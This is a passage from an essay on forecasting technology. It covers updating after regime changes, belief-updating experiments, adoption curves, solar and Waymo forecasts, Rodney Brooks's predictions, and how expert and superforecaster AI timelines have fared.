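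The same reasoning applies to the list of machines. If nothing has changed, the next machine has a 31% chance. If everything has changed, only the strawberry robot is relevant, and one success in one case gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. The forecast should be an average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of a change.

| Chance that the process has changed | Forecast for the next machine |
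|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 100% | 67% |

The last row shows that even if we are certain something has changed, we can't be nearly certain of the next success, because discarding the old data leaves very little evidence.

A new regime also rarely changes everything at once. When electric lasers replaced chemical ones, hazardous gases were no longer a problem, but beams still spread with distance. A forecaster should therefore ask which past failures had causes that no longer exist. Someone who has already multiplied the odds by 14 needs separate evidence of a new regime before raising the forecast again, or the same success will be counted twice.

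### How people misjudge a possible change

Companies have both overreacted and underreacted to early signs of change. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving resources to an X-ray manufacturing method and followed them, but the industry never made the shift. A decade earlier, the bicycle company Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market as a result. Massey and Wu (2005) tell both stories in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, but they warn against relying on them and report three experiments instead.

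In each trial, a computer began by drawing balls from a mostly red urn. Before every draw, it had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue urn. Participants knew this chance and the mix of colours in both urns. A setting was unstable if a switch was likely, and its signals were precise if the urns had very different mixes.

If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched depends heavily on the setting. It is 3% if the chance of a switch is 2% and one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue. It rises to 69% if the chance of a switch is 20% and the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, respectively.

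Massey and Wu found that people paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the setting. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most unstable setting with the most precise signals, they waited until the probability of a switch averaged 90%. In the most stable and noisy setting, they started predicting blue when that probability averaged 11%.

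In another version of the task, 40 different participants stated probabilities instead of predicting colours, and on average they underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. They still underreacted most in unstable settings with precise signals.

A long-promised technology probably starts out like the stable, noisy setting. Real changes are rare and announcements are unreliable, so people may overreact to a declaration of readiness. If the technology then begins to improve quickly and customers start producing good data, the same people may respond too slowly. The comparison is approximate, because Massey and Wu's participants knew the chance of a switch and technology forecasters don't. Practice may not correct these errors. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that experience improved performance significantly in some of 12 settings and hardly at all in others.

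### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar insensitivity to the quality of evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. When the decks were almost identical, participants treated the card as more than twice as strong a signal as it was. When the decks were very different, they treated it as about two-thirds as strong as it was. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

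Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to these answers. The table applies that curve to the strawberry robot, starting from 10% each time. The press release has a ratio of 1.06, like the company promise in the earlier example.

| News | Correct ratio | Ratio people would act on | Correct forecast | Likely forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 1.06 | 1.11 | 10.5% | 11% |
| Ministry's declaration | 4 | 3.1 | 31% | 26% |
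| Farm's full harvest | 14 | 6.3 | 61% | 41% |

The error on one press release is tiny, but such errors add up. Ten independent press releases should raise the forecast to 17%, but on this curve people would raise it to 23%. After the farm's harvest, the evidence that deserves the most attention, their forecast would be 20 points too low.

The curve comes from an experiment in which both decks were equally likely, so the table is only a rough guide for a 10% forecast. But the same pattern showed up in a second experiment, with starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50%, and in one with 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to those near the end. Prices of stock-market options also moved too much when a contract had months to run, but by the right amount or too little in its last two weeks. These results suggest that people are especially likely to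 overreact to news about a distant date.

The wording of a question may matter too. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the underlying situation and overreacted when forecasting outcomes. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes the same split across earlier research. A forecaster might therefore be too slow to accept that the robot has crossed its usefulness threshold, yet too quick to raise the forecast for next year's sales. Asking both questions and checking that the answers are consistent could expose the problem.

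### Do small steps suit a sudden break?

The best forecasters in a large tournament revised their forecasts often, but by small amounts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. Those who made frequent, small updates had an average Brier score of 0.29 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent updates.

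Small steps have advantages when a technology first appears to work. Most news is weak, early reports are often wrong, and frequent updates give the forecaster a chance to notice when a promised delivery hasn't arrived. These advantages don't necessarily rule out a jump from 10% to 61%.

People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. The small steps weren't the main cause of their success. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the final scores got up to 4% worse. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates.

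The tournament also contained few sudden breaks. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and nothing changed. On the remaining questions, the link between small updates and accuracy was only about a third as strong and not statistically significant, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them. Atanasov and colleagues think their main result would hold in less stable political conditions, since the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. They are less sure about fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. The first mRNA vaccine results were news of that kind, and a farm's first full harvest with a robot could be too.

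Updating too slowly after such news makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose the right forecast is 61%, but a cautious forecaster starts at 10% and adds five points a week. Over the first ten weekly forecasts, including the initial 10%, this would raise the expected Brier score by an average of about 0.10 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is a large increase, since always forecasting 50% gives a score of only 0.25.

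Even a forecaster who is good at predicting sudden breaks will make mostly small updates. With the probabilities given earlier, there was only a 7% chance that the farm would use the robot for a full harvest this year. The other 93% of the time, the forecast should fall from 10% to about 6%. A forecaster who follows many technologies would make many small downward revisions and an occasional very large upward one. Someone whose forecasts never jump has probably either found no strong evidence or failed to respond to it.

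## How quickly do technologies spread and improve once they work?

A forecaster can be right that a technology works and still be badly wrong about its effects, because those also depend on how many people use it and for what. One working laser battery can't protect a country whose air force needs 14. In the strawberry example, a full harvest on one farm raised the chance of routine use to 61%, but routine use meant only 20 farms out of 8,000.

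Forecasts of how fast a technology will spread can be too low or too high. Forecasts of solar power stayed far too low for years after panels had become much cheaper, while car executives' forecasts of self-driving cars were far too high.

### The S-shaped curve of adoption

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as suppliers expand and buyers copy each other, and slows down again as the technology runs out of new users. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

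users after t years = K ÷ (1 + (K/N − 1) × e^(−rt))

K is the ceiling that the number of users will eventually approach. N is the starting number of users, and r is the early growth rate.

Suppose 40 farms use the strawberry robot today and r is 0.5, so the number grows about 65% a year at first. The ceiling might be 800 farms if the robot suits only remote farms that can't hire pickers, but it is 8,000 if the robot suits every farm.

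| Years from now | Farms if the ceiling is 800 | Farms if the ceiling is 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 108 |
| 4 | 224 | 286 |
| 10 | 709 | 3,418 |
| 15 | 792 | 7,207 |

After two years, the forecasts differ by only eight farms. If r were 0.46 for the higher ceiling, they wouldn't differ at all. Early data are little help in estimating the ceiling because growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 40 farms, that share is 5% for the lower ceiling, so growth is only 5% slower than it would be with no ceiling. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling another way, such as by counting the farms on which the robot would be cheaper than hiring people. The ceiling will also rise if the robot improves.

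Early data on Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have led people to expect both too much and too little. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that they would reach a million by early 2026 if that growth continued. The actual figure in February 2026 was a little over 400,000 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

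Growth in California then slowed, and rides fell in May and June 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they recovered from about 288,000 a week in July and August to a record 357,000 in September. The dip coincided with a safety pause of more than two months in which Waymo kept its cars off freeways. Anyone who fitted an S-curve that summer could easily have mistaken the temporary dip for a sign that growth had reached its limit.

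### Why solar forecasts stayed too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that many governments and researchers rely on. In its main scenario, the agency repeatedly made the same mistake about solar power. In each edition, it raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that shows this pattern across successive editions.

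The 2018 edition went further and projected that yearly installations would fall until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). On an S-curve, yearly installations peak when adoption reaches half its ceiling, so a forecast that they will soon fall implies that solar power is already near that point.

The table compares three projections with the 593 GW of solar capacity added in 2024.

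| Projection | Expected yearly additions | Additions in 2024 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 6.6 times as high |
| Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, 2019 | No more than 120–125 GW through 2024 | At least 4.7 times as high |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | Peaking at 657 GW in 2040 | 90% of the peak, 16 years early |

The last row is the most surprising, because that scenario assumed the world would cut its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050.

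DW reported that the IEA answered its critics by saying the *Outlook* contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. This is a reasonable defence of any single edition, because each scenario depended on policy, just as the 1976 fusion plan depended on funding.

The defence is weaker for the whole series, because governments kept adding policies. The IEA also described its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function" (quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth*, 2020). The defence doesn't apply to the agency's separate five-year forecasts. According to RenewEconomy, critics calculated that the 2016 forecast had solar installations peaking that year. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) said the agency's market forecasts had long been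 much too low.

Hostility to solar power can't fully explain the low forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* notes that Greenpeace's projections were also too low. Market analysts underestimated solar too. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install 124–157 GW of solar in 2021, and it later raised the range to 160–209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

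Part of the problem was probably that the forecasts didn't account for the feedback between cost and demand. Extra production made panels cheaper, as Wright's law would predict, and cheaper panels attracted buyers who didn't need a subsidy. Energy models can also make a large amount of solar power look impractical by leaving out what would help a grid use it. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, write in pv magazine that the IEA's model seems to include only grid-scale batteries, which would leave out storage in homes and electric cars. They also think the model uses too little solar electricity to produce fuels.

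The LUT researchers expect yearly solar installations to reach 1,000 GW before 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. They favour an energy system based entirely on renewables, so their forecast deserves as much scrutiny as the IEA's. Solar power also has a limit, though earlier forecasters set it far too low.

### Self-driving cars: a broken promise or a success?

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and none of those 18 had come true by then.

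By late October 2026, people in 15 US cities could ride in a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, which add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco.

Both descriptions are accurate because the promise changed. In 2017 a "self-driving car" usually meant one that a family could buy and send anywhere, with nobody watching over it. The term now mostly refers to taxis that work within a mapped area and can get help from a person in a control centre.

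| Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A private car that drives itself anywhere, in any conditions | Doesn't exist |
| A driverless taxi that never needs human help | Not yet |
| A driverless taxi that sometimes gets remote help | Available in 15 US cities |
| A profitable driverless taxi business | Not demonstrated |
| Driverless cars that transform transport | No, with about one Waymo for every 72,000 American cars |

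Brooks argues that companies haven't delivered what they promised because their cars rely on remote helpers. In January 2026 he wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. Waymo's reports to California's regulator now suggest a much lower rate. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September, or about one every 206 miles and four per 100 rides. That count may leave out advice given to moving cars, so it doesn't completely settle the matter. Occasional remote help hardly matters to passengers, but investors have more reason to care because the helpers' wages reduce the savings from having no driver.

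The evidence on safety is stronger. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research group funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, compared with about 200 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage.

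Waymo itself reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, over 270 million miles to June 2026. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three in that distance.

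Other measures of progress are mixed. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 to 201, although its cars drove 18% more miles. Remote assistance per mile didn't change. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41% to 48%, perhaps because the company added cars faster than customers. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

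If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from 3,600, it would reach a million cars in about eight years. At 50% a year, the rate at which California rides grew in the year to September, it would take about 14 years. So someone who correctly predicted in 2017 that driverless taxis would work could still have been decades too early in predicting that taxi driving would disappear as a job.

### Brooks's four time scales

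Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad forecasts on confusion between four processes that move at different speeds:

1. A research idea typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. A "gold rush" often follows, with major refinements about every six months.
2. Hype can spread from a few specialists to the daily business press within months.
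3. Mass deployment typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
4. Reshaping the world's economy takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

Deployment can be much slower than refinement, so someone who sees refinements arriving every six months may expect it too soon. In 1987, a van built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself for 20 km on a freeway near Munich. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 33 years later.

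The four scales are a useful warning, but Brooks supports the numbers with selected examples instead of a systematic count. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. That doesn't answer the question. Answering it would require comparing adoption times for old and new technologies. His own scorecard mentions an old exception, the V-2 rocket. Germany first used it as a weapon in September 1944 and launched 3,172 of them in the war's last eight months, though a government at war can accept costs and failures that a taxi company can't.

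Brooks also made dated predictions in January 2018, so people can check his judgement. "Not before" a given year means he expected the event that year at the earliest.

| Prediction | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2022 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
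| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Reached in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 cities, with 15 more planned |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights |

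From a passenger's point of view, the first two predictions were too pessimistic, the second by eight years. Brooks disagrees because the cars have remote helpers and don't always stop where he asks. His objection is consistent with what he meant in 2018, but an earlier date would have been more useful to a city planning for fewer taxi drivers. Later versions of his table give 2021 for the first prediction, but Brooks originally wrote 2022.

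In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct about 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would be operating in ten cities by the end of 2026 and couldn't expand to 50 within another year. Waymo passed ten before the end of the summer, but he will probably still be right, since its announced plans add up to only 30 cities.

The list makes Brooks's record look better than it is. A "not before" prediction counts as correct even if the event comes fifty years late or never happens. His electric car prediction will count as correct, though he admits he was far too optimistic. Predictions with a deadline are riskier, and the one in the last row is failing. Brooks also admits he didn't foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. It launched 46 times in its first eight years and had launched 582 times in total by the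 end of the next eight.

### What sets the pace

A technology spreads only as fast as the slowest thing it depends on. If a company can double its production of robots every year but can train only 30% more mechanics, the number of working robots will soon grow by about 30% a year.

Solar power and driverless taxis differ most in who has to pay and how much they must commit. A household can buy a few panels for its own roof. Millions of such purchases can add up quickly, and the LUT researchers cite Pakistan's recent solar boom as an example. A taxi company has to pay for cars, depots and staff in each city before it earns much there. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Brooks expects that if Waymo and its closest rival, Amazon's Zoox, both fail, it will be many years before another American company can raise enough money to replace them.

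Manufacturing can hold back either solar panels or driverless taxis. In 2021 solar companies ran short of polysilicon, the material used in most panels, but new factories were due to open within months. Regulation is a bigger constraint for taxis. Waymo needed California's permission to expand into Sacramento and San Diego. It got permission in August 2026 but still had to introduce the service gradually.

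Demonstrations rarely show the repair and support work a technology needs. Brooks describes gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a Waymo door that a passenger left open. Waymo also needs cleaners, tow trucks and people to plug in its cars. Because remote assistance rises with mileage, Waymo will need more helpers as its fleet grows, unless each car comes to need less help.

The helpers must also cope with many problems at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested human confirmation. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent more requests than a staff sized for an ordinary Saturday could answer promptly, so stationary cars blocked junctions.

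Adoption can be slow even when the technology is ready. In 1996 engineers defined IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In 2014, 99% of internet traffic still used the old system. Engineers had improved it to serve more devices, so network owners could put off the change. Brooks says his rules of thumb would have predicted universal use of IPv6 by about 2010.

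Rare failures can be the biggest obstacle to a technology's spread. General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, was once ahead of Waymo. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian several metres after a human driver had hit them, and Cruise wasn't fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the whole service later that year and closed it in December 2024. By contrast, a faulty solar panel usually just reduces its owner's electricity supply slightly, and other people's panels stay in use.

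## How have forecasts of AI fared since AI began to work?

The most famous AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were much too optimistic. Most scored forecasts from 2022 onwards were too cautious, although company leaders and a few researchers kept predicting dates that were too early. AI that writes essays, fixes software and proves theorems came sooner than most forecasters expected, but driverless cars came years later than car executives had promised.

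### Were AI experts always too optimistic?

Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, according to Muehlhauser. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed the date back 16 years, to about 1994.

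Governments lost patience and cut funding. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation projects. After a critical report in 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how bad the slump in AI was. One calls 1975 to 1985 a boom, because companies were buying "expert systems", which applied specialists' rules to a narrow task. By 1986 one such program was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year.

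Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the early hype. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

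The best evidence about ordinary experts is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. So even near the peak of the hype, about three-quarters of these experts didn't make the overoptimistic prediction that people now associate with the whole field. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

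### Is AI always 20 years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed. Many people concluded that the wait for AI never changes.

That goes further than the evidence. The most common answer isn't necessarily a majority view, and published predictions come from an unusual set of people. In a similar collection, Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the forecasts to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and participants in one interview series from 2011 and 2012.

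Surveys are a better test because they put the same question to many researchers at once. The table gives the year by which respondents thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving. The definitions differ slightly, but those from 2016 onwards require machines that can do all, or almost all, of the tasks people can do.

| Survey | Even chance by | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* | 2040–2050 | About 27–37 |
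| 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 2047 | 24 |

From 2016 to 2022 the expected date barely changed, so the wait shortened only because time passed. Then the date moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The one sign of movement in the other direction came from people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. They moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

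### The survey that looked accurate

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. Six had proved too early and six too late, as you would expect from an unbiased group. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

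Alexander was impressed until he graded the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. By his count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the new respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

Some of these milestones had already been reached when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Perhaps people assumed they had misunderstood the question. But that doesn't explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which the researchers put four to ten years away and ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed.

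Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. If people always say "about six years" for a problem that seems fairly hard, and AI solves it in 2023, those who answered in 2016 will look like much better forecasters than those who answered in 2022, though both groups reasoned the same way. If respondents had done only this, their dates would have become six years later between the surveys. If they had stuck to their dates, the median would not have changed. It moved by three years.

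This explanation is plausible, but the grades are rough. In one table, Alexander lists AI as having matched people at transcribing varied accents in 2022, but in another, as still not having done so.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for machines able to do every *occupation* moved from 2164 to 2116. Since an occupation is largely a set of tasks, the 69-year gap between the two newer dates suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

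Another change of wording had a large effect. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. The 13-year jump is probably still real, because Grace and colleagues used the same mixture of wordings in both rounds, and surveying more conferences seems to have made little difference.

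But the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Many of these tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates could not move as much earlier. Even so, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' forecasts of what AI would do next far less than their general sense of how close AI was.

### When would AI solve a famous mathematics problem?

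The largest errors were about mathematics. The 2023 respondents thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI used 88 hours of AI work to solve the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

Other forecasters seem to have done better, but they were answering different questions.

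| Who answered | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 AI researchers in 2023 | A leading laboratory could build an AI that solves such problems within a year, if it chose to | Even chance by about 2050 |
| Experts and superforecasters in 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute recognises the solution | About 20% by 2030 |
| 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

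The first forecast was more than 20 years too late. The other two depend on institutions as well as on AI. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only if mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years have passed since it appeared in a qualifying publication. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. A similar delay would last until 2033, so the 20% forecast could still resolve as "no" even though AI has already done the mathematics.

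The 20% forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The experts disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of success by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

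One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave 40% for 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says the biggest influence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. The timing was almost exactly right, although a rival solved one first. Promoters' dates usually deserve little weight, but Hassabis probably knew something that outsiders didn't.

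### Superforecasters against experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three are scores that language models reached on standard tests.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
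|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters more so. The four results should count as little more than a single surprise, because one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, probably explains most of each. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 (the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities for each result).

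Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. Experts were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect more from the technologies they work on, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

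Individual members of both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

### Forecasts that were too fast

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had largely adjusted their forecasts to the speed of its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030.

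| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
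| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was good, but less remarkable than it looks, because a new OpenAI model had raised the record to 24% around the time people were answering. The group slightly overestimated progress on software repairs.

Others expected far more. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as a miss, along with predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and join the workforce as "agents" that year. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The site's editors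 choose the loudest predictions, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges company leaders less harshly. Looking back over 18 months, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts also underestimated it, and that leaders overestimated it only slightly. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late was still wrong on its due date.

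When a forecast is detailed, we can measure how much it overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, but they published a result that counted against them.

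### How people changed their minds in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. Its definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel would also have to agree that this had happened.

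The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by roughly 2057.

Superforecasters, who had predicted slower progress than experts in 2022, now predicted slightly faster progress. But some of the panel's forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. Experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would manage 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, the evaluation group METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

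Several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts much further in November, after the results in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

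Patel argues that AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research contains more of these than mathematics does. Once AI can do that research, he expects it to compress many years of progress into one. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it.

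The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious about the second step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he doubts that better AI could keep accelerating research for long with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. He gives about a 20% chance that such a feedback loop produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* writers, gives more than 50%. Erdil has also changed his forecast. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, he expected AGI to take another three decades, and his median for full automation is now 2040.

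These dates are easy to misread unless they appear beside the events they refer to.

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks | 2047 |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | AI does nearly all non-physical professional work, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if it happens this century |
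| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
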